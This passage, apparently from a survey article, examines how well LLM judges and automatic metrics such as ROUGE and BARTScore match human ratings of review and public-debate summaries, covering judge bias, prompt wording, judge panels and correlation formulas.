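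GPT-4o with Omni-Prompt did best. Its correlation was 0.82 for relevance and 0.77 for faithfulness, but only 0.68 for sentiment consistency, which measures whether a summary conveys the right sentiment when customers disagree.

The researchers report that Llama-3.1-8B scored summaries too low and Mistral-7B v0.3 scored them too high, and they attribute the weaker correlations to this. That can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting half a point from every summary changes neither their order nor the Spearman correlation. The shift lowers the correlation only when it is uneven, for example when a generous judge gives a 5 to both a good summary and an excellent one. The researchers also found that the older prompts inflated scores compared with theirs, and they credit the percentage ranges for part of the improvement.

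There are two reasons for caution. First, the study ran each judge 100 times per summary with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. At that setting, a model nearly always repeats its most likely answer, so the average is little better than a single whole-number score. Second, some of the published correlations look like copying errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, all 14 figures are identical for Omni-Prompt and Spectra-Prompts, which is very unlikely with two different prompts. The OP-Prompts results for version 0.2 of Mistral-7B and for Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times larger, differ in only one figure out of 14. The row containing the 0.74 has no such duplicate, but differences of a few hundredths elsewhere in the table deserve little weight.

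The study also had 300 people compare these summaries with summaries of reviews alone, and they preferred the combined ones in 87% of their answers. This result is not evidence about faithfulness. It is also unsurprising, since three of the five questions were explicitly about specifications or technical details, which a summary of reviews alone is unlikely to include.

### Judges that favour their relatives

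All five judges in the multi-source study also wrote some of the summaries. In SummEval-OP, ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B both wrote and judged summaries. This overlap could bias the scores, because models may not judge their own writing fairly.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that people had already compared. GPT-3.5's summaries got the higher average score even in the pairs where people preferred the writer's. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may score summaries by the same criteria that GPT-3.5, a related model, followed when writing them. They also point out that people barely agreed about these pairs (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so the preferences are an unreliable standard.

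A judge that gives its own summaries high marks may simply write well. To separate the two explanations, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as a measure of quality. Slightly simplified, they fitted this equation for each judge:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

In their made-up example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people rate two texts at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the one another model wrote and 0.65 to the one it wrote itself.

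The real data came from nine models, which answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers. A third of the prompts asked for news summaries. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their family. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias. For most models, self-bias was smaller on summaries than on open-ended questions.

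Some of these patterns did not hold for faithfulness. Mistral Large's bias towards its own summaries was stronger on faithfulness than on other dimensions, while Llama 3 8B marked its own summaries down heavily, although people saw little difference between the models. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge's self-bias will always favour its own summaries.

The models' scores were close enough for even these small biases to matter. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only 0.02, about the size of the bias. The choice of which of these two served as judge could therefore have determined which scored higher.

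Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend that developers with enough human ratings estimate the bias and subtract it. For developers who have no ratings, they suggest a panel of judges from several model families. Picking a judge whose family wrote none of the summaries is a cheaper precaution. Neither precaution helps if all the judges favor something people don't, such as smooth, balanced prose.

### How much the wording matters

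Siledar and colleagues reworded their definition of aspect coverage in two ways and reran OP-I-Prompt with Mistral-7B. The correlation with human ratings was 0.82 with the original definition and 0.82 and 0.81 with the new ones. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because they changed only the definition, for one dimension, and kept its meaning.

Changes of tone matter more. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models score 700 SummEval summaries, first with an ordinary prompt and then in the role of a strict judge. The average score fell from 3.94 to 3.67, further below the human average of 4.29, and the root mean square error grew from 0.68 to 0.88 points. The Spearman correlation hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. A developer who rejects every summary scoring below 4 therefore has to account for the judge's tone, though one who only wants to rank summaries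 can probably ignore it.

The ordinary prompt also produced scores below the human average, so LLM judges aren't always too generous. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) presents a way to tell whether a low score reflects a strict judge or a poor summary. It applies a statistical model to the ratings of 17 open-weight judges to estimate each judge's severity separately from the quality of the summaries.

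A carelessly worded criterion can distort a judge's scores more than a strict tone. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on SummEval. For fluency, Krippendorff's alpha between judge and experts was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, both worse than chance agreement. One likely cause is that the rubric required text without formatting problems, while all the summaries in SummEval are in lower case. The experts evidently overlooked this, and the judges may have penalised it every time. In opinion summaries, a phrase such as "supported by the reviews" could cause similar disagreement if people take it to mean several reviews and the judge accepts one.

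A judge may give the same summary different scores on different runs, even with a fixed prompt. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used Llama 3.1 to decide whether summaries were consistent with their sources. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% for a single run to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Voting removes some of the randomness, but it doesn't make a weak judge much better.

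Pairwise comparisons add another source of error. When GPT-4 compared two summaries of the same set of news articles for faithfulness or coverage, it tended to favour the second one, especially when the two were similar in quality, according to *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023). The standard remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same summary wins twice.

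These results make it hard to interpret a score from "an LLM judge" without further details. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 45 questions for researchers who use LLM judges. It covers the model's version and the date of use, the structure of the prompt, how the final score is computed, and whether anyone has tested the judge's validity and reliability. Siledar and colleagues would do well on most of it. They give exact model versions, complete prompts and the number of runs, so another team can repeat the experiment while the models remain available.

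### Scores near the top

*Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports an extreme case of lenient scoring, in which GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system 5 out of 5 for consistency. Because the scores were identical, they could not correlate with human ratings of that system's summaries.

High scores can be right, since people also gave most of the summaries in SummEval-OP a 4 or 5. But one invented detail may be all that lowers an otherwise good summary from a 5 to a 4, and a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 will miss it.

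Weighted scores help if the judge is at least less certain about the flawed summary. Percentage ranges and an explanation before the score should also help, as the boots example suggests. For faithfulness, it would make more sense to have the judge list and count the unsupported statements, because a count such as "one statement out of eight has no support" is harder to inflate than a general impression.

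### Newer judges and the people they agree with

Haldar and colleagues' results are more encouraging for consistency than for fluency. SummEval's consistency criterion concerns whether a summary contradicts its source. On this criterion, alpha was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 3.5. Both models have 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest available, but the sources are single news articles rather than conflicting reviews.

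The study then tested whether the models' internal computations contained information about the summaries that their scores did not reflect. The researchers recorded the numbers each model computed just before it output a score, and trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of those numbers. For consistency, the classifier reached an alpha of 0.69 with Qwen 3.5, well above the 0.53 for the model's own scores. With Gemma 3 it reached only 0.56, below the 0.64 for the model's own scores. The classifier had an advantage because it had learned from the experts' ratings of 1,280 other summaries, often of the same articles. A judge's internal computations may therefore contain information about faithfulness that its scores do not reflect, but the evidence comes from only one of the two models.

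A judge's correlation with human ratings also depends on which people gave the ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge had a correlation of 0.55 with SummEval's experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. The experts' ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article, so the crowdworkers may have been responding to the news more than to the summaries.

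*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of code summaries, finds that when people disagree, pooling their ratings often makes an LLM judge appear to match or surpass people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* examines summaries of public deliberation, where people have opinions of their own, and finds no correlation above 0.4 between LLM and human judges.

### Panels of judges

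Ten human raters give a more accurate average than three. Using several LLM judges may also improve accuracy, depending on how the judges differ and how their scores are combined.

Song and colleagues had two copies of the same model debate a summary's score, one prompted to be strict and the other lenient. The copies scored the summary separately, then exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds, and the final score was the average of the two. The debate took ten responses per judgement instead of one, but the average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.41, and the typical error rose from 0.68 to 0.81 points.

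The strict judge was the main problem. The agreed score fell well to the strict side of the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges' separate scores. When both copies of the model had the same neutral prompt, the debate did almost no harm but didn't help either, with a correlation of 0.45. This is to be expected, because two copies of a model can add little to each other's judgements. Using different models for the two roles didn't solve the problem. With Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and the 12B version as the lenient one, the error was 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the 27B model alone.

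Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, had more success with a panel of judges that work independently. They started with ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For each judge, they trained a program to predict from a text's length, complexity and topic whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. For each new text, the system selects the judges predicted to be most reliable and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

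They tested this on summaries and on answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. The table shows Kendall's tau with human ratings of whether the answers were grounded in those documents.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Judges selected for each text | 0.68 |
| All ten judges, with fixed weights learned from human ratings | 0.65 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, simple average | 0.58 |

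A simple average of ten judges did worse than the best single judge, so adding a weak judge can hurt the average more than its independent opinion helps. The best judge also depended on the question. For summaries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether the content was grounded in the source but one of the weakest judges of completeness. A developer who wants to measure both may therefore need a different judge for each.

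The system learns from human ratings which judges to choose for each text, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas. Li and colleagues trained it on existing collections of rated texts, so a team that summarises hotel reviews would probably have to collect some ratings of its own. The raters would also have to agree on what counts as faithful. If they accept "The rooms were dirty" because one guest wrote it, the system will learn to choose judges that accept it too.

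## How closely the metrics follow human ratings of review summaries

Human ratings are needed to choose between judges and to find out whether any metric can be trusted. For review summaries, most ratings come from OpinSummEval, which uses Yelp reviews, and SummEval-OP, which uses Amazon reviews. The two collections lead to opposite conclusions about BARTScore, and only SummEval-OP includes ratings of faithfulness.

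### The two formulas

Suppose M systems each summarise the reviews of N businesses. Let xᵢⱼ be the metric's score for system j's summary of business i, zᵢⱼ the human rating of the same summary, and C a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Shen and Wan report both levels of correlation:

- system-level correlation = C((x̄₁, …, x̄ₘ), (z̄₁, …, z̄ₘ)), where x̄ⱼ = (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ and z̄ⱼ = (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ
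- summary-level correlation = (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ C((xᵢ₁, …, xᵢₘ), (zᵢ₁, …, zᵢₘ))

A system-level figure from OpinSummEval compares two lists of only 14 numbers, although 1,400 summaries lie behind them.

The names vary between papers. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the second formula "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a third calculation, which puts all the summaries of all the inputs into one list. Readers comparing two papers have to check the formulas.

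The choice of correlation formula also affects which metric looks best. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, ranked 32 metrics using 12 combinations of formula and coefficient. On the SummEval news summaries, no two combinations produced the same ranking. They then repeatedly split each dataset's inputs in half at random and checked whether the metrics ranked the same on both halves. Overall, system-level correlation was the least stable of the four formulas, and Kendall's tau was the least stable of the three coefficients.

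Shen and Wan's main results use system-level correlations and Kendall's tau, so small differences between metrics in their study mean little. But Gao and colleagues found that these are least affected by how finely a metric divides its scale, which helps when comparing metrics that output decimals with an LLM judge that outputs whole numbers from 1 to 5.

### Kendall's tau by hand

The table gives the average human ratings and two automatic scores for all 14 systems in OpinSummEval, sorted from best to worst on sentiment consistency. BARTScore here is the version that uses the reviews as input, and scores closer to zero are better.

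| System | Aspect relevance | Self-coherence | Sentiment consistency | Readability | ROUGE-1 | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.95 | 4.19 | 4.09 | 4.39 | 26.6 | −1.80 |
| LexRank | 3.48 | 4.17 | 3.96 | 3.78 | 24.5 | −0.44 |
| BertCent | 3.44 | 4.04 | 3.96 | 3.72 | 26.7 | −1.76 |
| PEGASUS | 3.57 | 4.05 | 3.85 | 3.78 | 27.5 | −1.85 |
| T5 | 3.45 | 4.02 | 3.80 | 3.56 | 27.1 | −1.95 |
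| BART | 3.68 | 4.10 | 3.77 | 4.12 | 31.5 | −1.97 |
| Copycat | 3.33 | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.94 | 29.5 | −2.10 |
| COOP | 3.41 | 3.95 | 3.56 | 3.87 | 35.4 | −2.05 |
| PlanSum | 3.26 | 3.93 | 3.47 | 3.70 | 34.8 | −2.34 |
| DenoiseSum | 3.15 | 3.54 | 3.45 | 3.07 | 30.1 | −4.02 |
| OpinionDigest | 3.14 | 3.86 | 3.41 | 3.03 | 29.3 | −2.59 |
| MeanSum | 2.91 | 3.74 | 3.29 | 3.28 | 28.9 | −3.01 |
| RecurSum | 2.78 | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.99 | 33.2 | −3.00 |
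| Opinosis | 1.97 | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.52 | 13.4 | −2.87 |

GPT-3.5 has the best human ratings on all four dimensions, but its ROUGE-1 score ranks twelfth, below the average of 28.5. COOP has the highest ROUGE-1 score but ranks eighth on sentiment consistency.

Four of these systems are enough to show why ROUGE's tau is negative. LexRank, BART, COOP and GPT-3.5 form six pairs.

| Pair | Higher ROUGE-1 | Higher sentiment consistency | Same order? |
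|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank and BART | BART | LexRank | No |
| LexRank and COOP | COOP | LexRank | No |
| LexRank and GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Yes |
| BART and COOP | COOP | BART | No |
| BART and GPT-3.5 | BART | GPT-3.5 | No |
| COOP and GPT-3.5 | COOP | GPT-3.5 | No |

One pair agrees and five disagree, so tau = (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67.

Shen and Wan report a tau of −0.29 for all 14 systems, but their published averages give −0.26. ROUGE and the human ratings rank 33 of the 91 pairs of systems in the same order and 57 in the opposite order, with one tie. The difference in tau is probably because the published ROUGE scores of eight systems come from those systems' original papers, which may have used other programs or settings. Shen and Wan computed BARTScore themselves, and the same calculation for it gives 80 agreements, 10 disagreements and a tau of 0.77, which matches their figure.

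Opinosis, which rearranges fragments of the reviews, comes last on both ROUGE-1 and sentiment consistency, so it accounts for 13 of the 33 agreements between them. Without Opinosis, tau would be −0.47. When there are so few systems, one very bad system can make a metric look considerably better.

### Twenty-six metrics on the Yelp summaries

Shen and Wan tested 26 metrics, some in several versions. The table shows the system-level tau for some of them. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words missing from the reviews, and SummaQA uses a question-answering model.

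| Metric | Aspect relevance | Self-coherence | Sentiment consistency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Use the reference summary* | | | | |
| ROUGE-1 | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| BARTScore, reference to summary | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| *Need no reference summary* | | | | |
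| BARTScore, reviews to summary | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| BLANC | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| SummaQA (model's confidence) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| QAFactEval | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| SummaC, whole documents | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT with a handwritten prompt | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

With 14 systems, tau has to reach about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero, and none of the ROUGE figures comes close. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from ROUGE scores about how people would rank these systems, but the evidence is too weak to show that ROUGE ranks them backwards.

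The two versions of BARTScore allow the cleanest comparison in the table, because they use the same model and differ only in whether it scores the summary against the reference or the reviews. For sentiment consistency, tau rises from 0.15 with the reference to 0.77 with the reviews. This is good evidence that the references are a large part of why metrics agree poorly with human ratings. Shen and Wan suspect this too, because metrics that need no reference generally did better in their tests.

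Some metrics that need no reference still follow human ratings poorly. Perplexity, which reflects how predictable the wording is, has correlations between −0.24 and 0.00 when computed with the older language model GPT-2. G-Eval's results also depend on the model used as the judge. With text-ada-001, a small and cheap model, G-Eval reached significance only on sentiment consistency, and only in one of its two versions.

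Shen and Wan present most of their other explanations as conjectures. They believe that BARTScore benefits from BART's power as a language model. They suspect that SummaC does poorly because it focuses on facts while the raters focused on sentiment, and because opinions scattered over several reviews cause classifier errors. They offer three possible reasons why ChatGPT generally did better with their own prompt than with G-Eval: the different wording, the longer input, and evaluation steps that came without worked examples. They didn't run experiments to separate the effects of these three differences.

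SummaC did better with whole documents than with single sentences in these tests, at 0.40 versus 0.22 for sentiment consistency. It also did better with whole documents in Malon's tests.

### Why the summary-level figures are so low

Most of these metrics did much worse at ordering the summaries of a single business. The next table gives their summary-level taus.

| Metric | Aspect relevance | Self-coherence | Sentiment consistency | Readability |
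|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Use the reference summary* | | | | |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| BARTScore, reference to summary | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| *Need no reference summary* | | | | |
| BARTScore, reviews to summary | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BLANC | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
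| SummaQA (model's confidence) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| QAFactEval | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| SummaC, whole documents | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT with a handwritten prompt | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

BARTScore's Kendall's tau with human ratings of sentiment consistency drops from 0.77 when it ranks systems to 0.34 when it ranks summaries of the same business. Ignoring ties, this means it orders about 88% of system pairs as people do, but only 67% of summary pairs. The highest summary-level tau for any metric is ChatGPT's 0.42 for readability, which corresponds to 71% of pairs. For aspect relevance, the highest is 0.30, or 65% of pairs.

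Averaging probably explains most of the drop, since a metric's random mistakes on single summaries largely cancel out over 100 businesses. The human ratings are probably not the main cause, because the two annotators' final scores agreed closely.

ROUGE-1 shows the opposite pattern, with a tau of 0.11 for summaries and −0.12 for systems on aspect relevance. One possible reason is that a summary gains points both when it happens to mention the same aspects as the reference, which raters also reward, and when it sounds like a customer, which some systems do every time. Averaging over many businesses removes much of the first effect and leaves the second.

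FactSim shows the same gap between the two levels. All of these metrics are more useful for choosing a system than for choosing between two summaries of the same restaurant.

### Faithfulness on the Amazon summaries

Siledar and colleagues compared metrics with their raters' faithfulness scores at the summary level, using Spearman's rho.

| Metric | Rho with faithfulness ratings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −0.35 |
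| BERTScore | −0.34 |
| BARTScore | −0.33 |
| SummaC | 0.25 |
| LLM judges using GPT-3.5 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.89 |

The judges are far ahead of every other metric. The human figure in the table is much higher still, but it is inflated because it compares each rater's scores after discussion with an average that includes those same scores. Even if three people scored at random, each would have a correlation of about 0.58 with their joint average. The judges' correlations aren't raised in this way, because their scores aren't part of the average.

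The table in which the 0.89 appears carries a first-round label, but the equivalent figure from the first round, before discussion, is 0.83.

A fairer benchmark is a fourth person whose scores don't enter the average. Suppose this person agreed with each of the three raters as well as they agreed with one another before discussion. If the three raters are equally good and their scores vary by the same amount, the fourth person's expected correlation with their average is 3r ÷ √(3 + 6r), where r is the correlation between two raters. Before discussion, r averaged 0.65, which gives 0.74. This figure is rough because the formula is exact only for ordinary (Pearson) correlations. Still, if the judges' results use first-round ratings, a GPT-3.5 judge with a correlation of 0.70 followed the raters about as closely as another rater would have.

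The mix of summaries makes a correlation of 0.70 easier to reach. Three of the 13 summaries of each product came from systems older than today's language models, and people rated those systems worst. If people always ranked these three summaries last, a metric that did the same but gave the other ten identical scores would have a correlation of 0.73. The judges may well be able to tell the other ten apart, but a correlation of 0.70 doesn't prove it.

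The choice of prompt matters less for faithfulness than for some other dimensions. Siledar and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the judge, divided its 100 responses per summary into ten groups, and computed each group's correlation with human ratings. For faithfulness, the correlations averaged 0.54 with OP-I-Prompt and 0.53 with G-Eval, which is no real difference. For aspect coverage, they averaged 0.74 with OP-I-Prompt and 0.58 with G-Eval. G-Eval did better on fluency, averaging 0.48 compared with 0.38 for OP-I-Prompt.

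### Why ROUGE and BERTScore turn negative

A correlation of −0.35 means summaries that shared more words with the references tended to get lower faithfulness ratings. This may be because the references themselves scored 3.98 for faithfulness, lower than the summaries from every large language model.

| Summaries by | Faithfulness | Relevance | Aspect coverage | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
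| GPT-4 | 4.96 | 3.52 | 4.93 | 4.83 |
| Solar-10.7B | 4.72 | 4.20 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 4.71 | 4.25 | 4.22 | 4.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.56 | 4.35 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.62 | 4.25 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| Zephyr-7B | 4.54 | 4.08 | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.49 | 3.77 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.43 | 4.09 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.35 | 3.92 | 3.96 | 3.92 |

People rated the references lower than the language models' summaries, yet a metric that measures similarity to the references gives higher scores to summaries that resemble them. The older systems learned to write from reviews and share the references' first-person style, while a language model asked for a summary usually describes what customers thought. ROUGE would then score the older systems higher because of their style, even though people would mark them down for made-up content.

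A rough calculation shows how easily tau can become negative. The 13 summaries of a product form 78 pairs, 36 of which match a summary from a large language model with one from an older system or a person. If ROUGE's ordering agreed with people's on only a quarter of these 36 pairs and half of the other 42, it would agree on 30 pairs and disagree on 48. Tau would be −0.23, even though ROUGE did no worse than chance on the pairs within each group.

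Siledar and colleagues show that the correlations are negative and that people preferred the models' summaries. They conclude that references and the metrics that use them are inadequate for judging language models. The explanation given here for the negative correlations is an inference from their ratings. They could test it by rewriting the references in the third person, without changing the content, and recomputing ROUGE.

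The correlation might not be negative with better references. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human summaries beat those of five language models in 70% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model and the collection. Summaries of that quality would make much better references, though word overlap would still be a crude measure of how close another summary comes to them.

### BARTScore's two results

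The gap between BARTScore's 0.77 on the Yelp summaries and its −0.33 on the Amazon ones is partly due to the first being a system-level tau and the second a summary-level rho. Siledar and colleagues also list summary-level rhos for OpinSummEval, using their own names for Shen and Wan's dimensions. There BARTScore gets 0.28 for aspect coverage, 0.35 for coherence, 0.41 for sentiment consistency and 0.42 for fluency. The gap is still large, and it has no established explanation. Reference summaries can't explain it if both studies used BARTScore to score summaries against the reviews.

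The Yelp averages don't support the idea that BARTScore agrees with people more on Yelp than on Amazon because of its known preference for copied text. The Yelp collection includes three extractive systems, two of which (LexRank and BertCent) people rated highly, while every Amazon summary is abstractive. Without those three systems, however, BARTScore orders 50 of the remaining 55 pairs of systems as people do on sentiment consistency, and tau rises to 0.82.

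A general bias against language models doesn't explain this either, because GPT-3.5 has the third-best BARTScore of the 14 systems and the best of the abstractive ones. Newer chat models may write longer and more freely worded summaries than GPT-3.5, which would make each word less predictable from the reviews, but one GPT-3.5 system is too little evidence to tell.

Differences in the dimensions rated could explain part of the gap, since nobody rated the Yelp summaries for faithfulness. They probably don't explain all of it, because Siledar and colleagues describe BARTScore as doing very poorly in general.

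The two teams may also have run BARTScore differently. In the Amazon study, its −0.33 is almost the same as the figures for ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, as we would expect if the program had compared the summaries with the references. Siledar and colleagues class BARTScore as reference-free, so this is only a possibility, but another team could check it quickly by running both versions on the published summaries. Until someone does, BARTScore's good result on Yelp is a poor reason to use it on the output of current models.

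SummaC correlates less strongly with human ratings on Yelp, but its results are more consistent across datasets. Its rho is 0.20 for sentiment consistency on Yelp and 0.25 for faithfulness on Amazon, both too low for choosing between two summaries.

### Newer judges on the same ratings

Siledar and colleagues reran OpinSummEval with newer judges. The table gives summary-level rhos.

| Judge | Fluency | Coherence | Aspect coverage | Sentiment consistency |
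|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, Shen and Wan's prompt | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, G-Eval | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, OP-I-Prompt | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, G-Eval | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B, OP-Prompts | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, OP-I-Prompt | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Mistral-7B, a small open model, did about as well as ChatGPT-3.5, and better on sentiment consistency. With Mistral-7B, OP-I-Prompt ties with G-Eval on fluency and sentiment consistency, does worse on coherence, and leads by 0.02 on aspect coverage, although Siledar and colleagues write that it outperforms the alternatives with open models on this data.

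The same judge with the same prompt has a correlation with human ratings of aspect coverage of 0.82 on SummEval-OP and 0.38 here. Differences between the collections must account for most of that gap. The Amazon summaries vary more in quality, from an old system with an average faithfulness of 1.38 to GPT-4, and large differences are easier to detect. The definitions and raters also differ, and Siledar and colleagues designed their prompts around their own definitions. Developers should therefore not expect a judge that reaches 0.82 on one collection of opinion summaries to do as well on another site's reviews.

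Later results from the same research group partly contradict the explanation based on quality. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization*, all 14 summaries of each product come from language models, whose average faithfulness ratings range only from 3.86 to 4.15. GPT-4o as the judge still reached a rho of 0.77 for faithfulness. That suggests a good judge can separate summaries of similar quality, at least when it can check many of the statements against a specification sheet. But besides the repeated figures, the results also show one judge with a tau of 0.82 and a rho of 0.61 for specificity, which is odd because tau is normally smaller than rho on the same data.

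*Themis* (2024), which presents a language model for evaluating generated text, lists OpinSummEval's 5,600 ratings among its datasets. Any evaluation model trained on those ratings needs to be tested on a different collection, because testing it on the same ratings would inflate its correlation with human ratings.

*Rehearse With User* (2025), a study of summaries tailored to individual shoppers, used the Mistral-7B judge with OP-I-Prompt to score aspect coverage and sentiment consistency. In its experiments, completely irrelevant texts still averaged more than 2 out of 5. The judge can give such scores and still correlate highly with human ratings, because the correlations depend only on the order of the scores. But a developer who rejects only summaries that score below 2 could accept irrelevant texts. The researchers responded by widening the scale to 0–100 and having the judge evaluate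 summaries sentence by sentence.

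## Summaries of public debate, judged by people who hold a view

When the sources are citizens' comments on a public question, evaluators can ask people whether a summary captures their opinion. The answer can matter in US rulemaking, for example, where agencies invite comments on proposed rules, and the comments and the agency's replies form the official record that must support the final rule. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which examines 1,260 comments on what shops must stock to accept food stamps, argues that the usual evaluation methods can't show whether a language model's account of such comments is faithful.

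### How DeliberationBank works

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, revised 2026) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions, summaries and ratings. For each of ten questions, the researchers recruited a separate group of 300 people in the US to write their opinions. Five of the questions call for taking a side, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and the other five are open, such as what people think of tipping.

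Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, then summarised sets of 10, 20, 30 or more of these 3,000 opinions. Each model ran three times on each set, which produced 750 summaries. Finally, the researchers recruited 4,500 new people, six for each summary. These annotators wrote down their own opinion on the question before they rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Representativeness: how far the summary reflects the annotator's own perspective.
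- Informativeness: how much useful information it provides.
- Neutrality: whether it presents a balanced and unbiased view.
- Policy approval: whether the annotator would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions.

Each annotator also compared the summary with a second one about the same question. Having annotators write before reading a summary was sensible, because a summary can easily change what people think or remind them of arguments they would not have made.

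None of the four dimensions measures whether the summary is supported by the opinions it is based on. Annotators are not asked to read those opinions, so they cannot notice when the model has made up an argument.

### What an outsider's rating measures

The opinions the models summarised did not include the annotators' own. A low representativeness score can therefore mean either that the summary left out an annotator's view or that the sources never contained it. Only the first is a fault in the summary. The second must happen often when the sets of opinions are small. If one person in ten holds a view, about 35% of random sets of ten opinions won't include it.

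A summary can even score higher for including a point that no commenter made. Suppose ten people comment on tipping and none mentions waiters' low wages. If a model adds a sentence about wages because the subject usually comes up in this debate, annotators who care about it are likely to rate the summary higher.

The ratings thus measure how well a summary represents the wider public more than how faithful it is to the people who commented. Policymakers may well care more about the wider public. But to measure faithfulness, the researchers would have had to show the original 3,000 participants summaries of sets that included their own comments.

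Annotators may also disagree about what it takes to reflect a perspective. If one sentence in a ten-sentence summary accurately states the case against tariffs, one opponent of tariffs might give the summary a 5, while another gives it a 2 because the other nine sentences are about something else.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) avoided this ambiguity by producing several statements instead of one summary. They surveyed 100 US residents about abortion and used GPT-4o to turn the answers into five statements, each expressing a complete position. Then they asked 100 other residents how well each statement captured their view, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). These raters were also outsiders, but deliberately so, because the statements were meant to represent US residents in general.

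The researchers matched 20 people to each of five statements to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The matching accounts for much of this success. People rated their matched statement 5.31 on average, but the average over all ten statements in the survey was 2.74. The other five statements came from a single request to GPT-4o. When the researchers matched people to these in the same way, 78 gave their statement one of the top two ratings.

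### Why language models predict these ratings poorly

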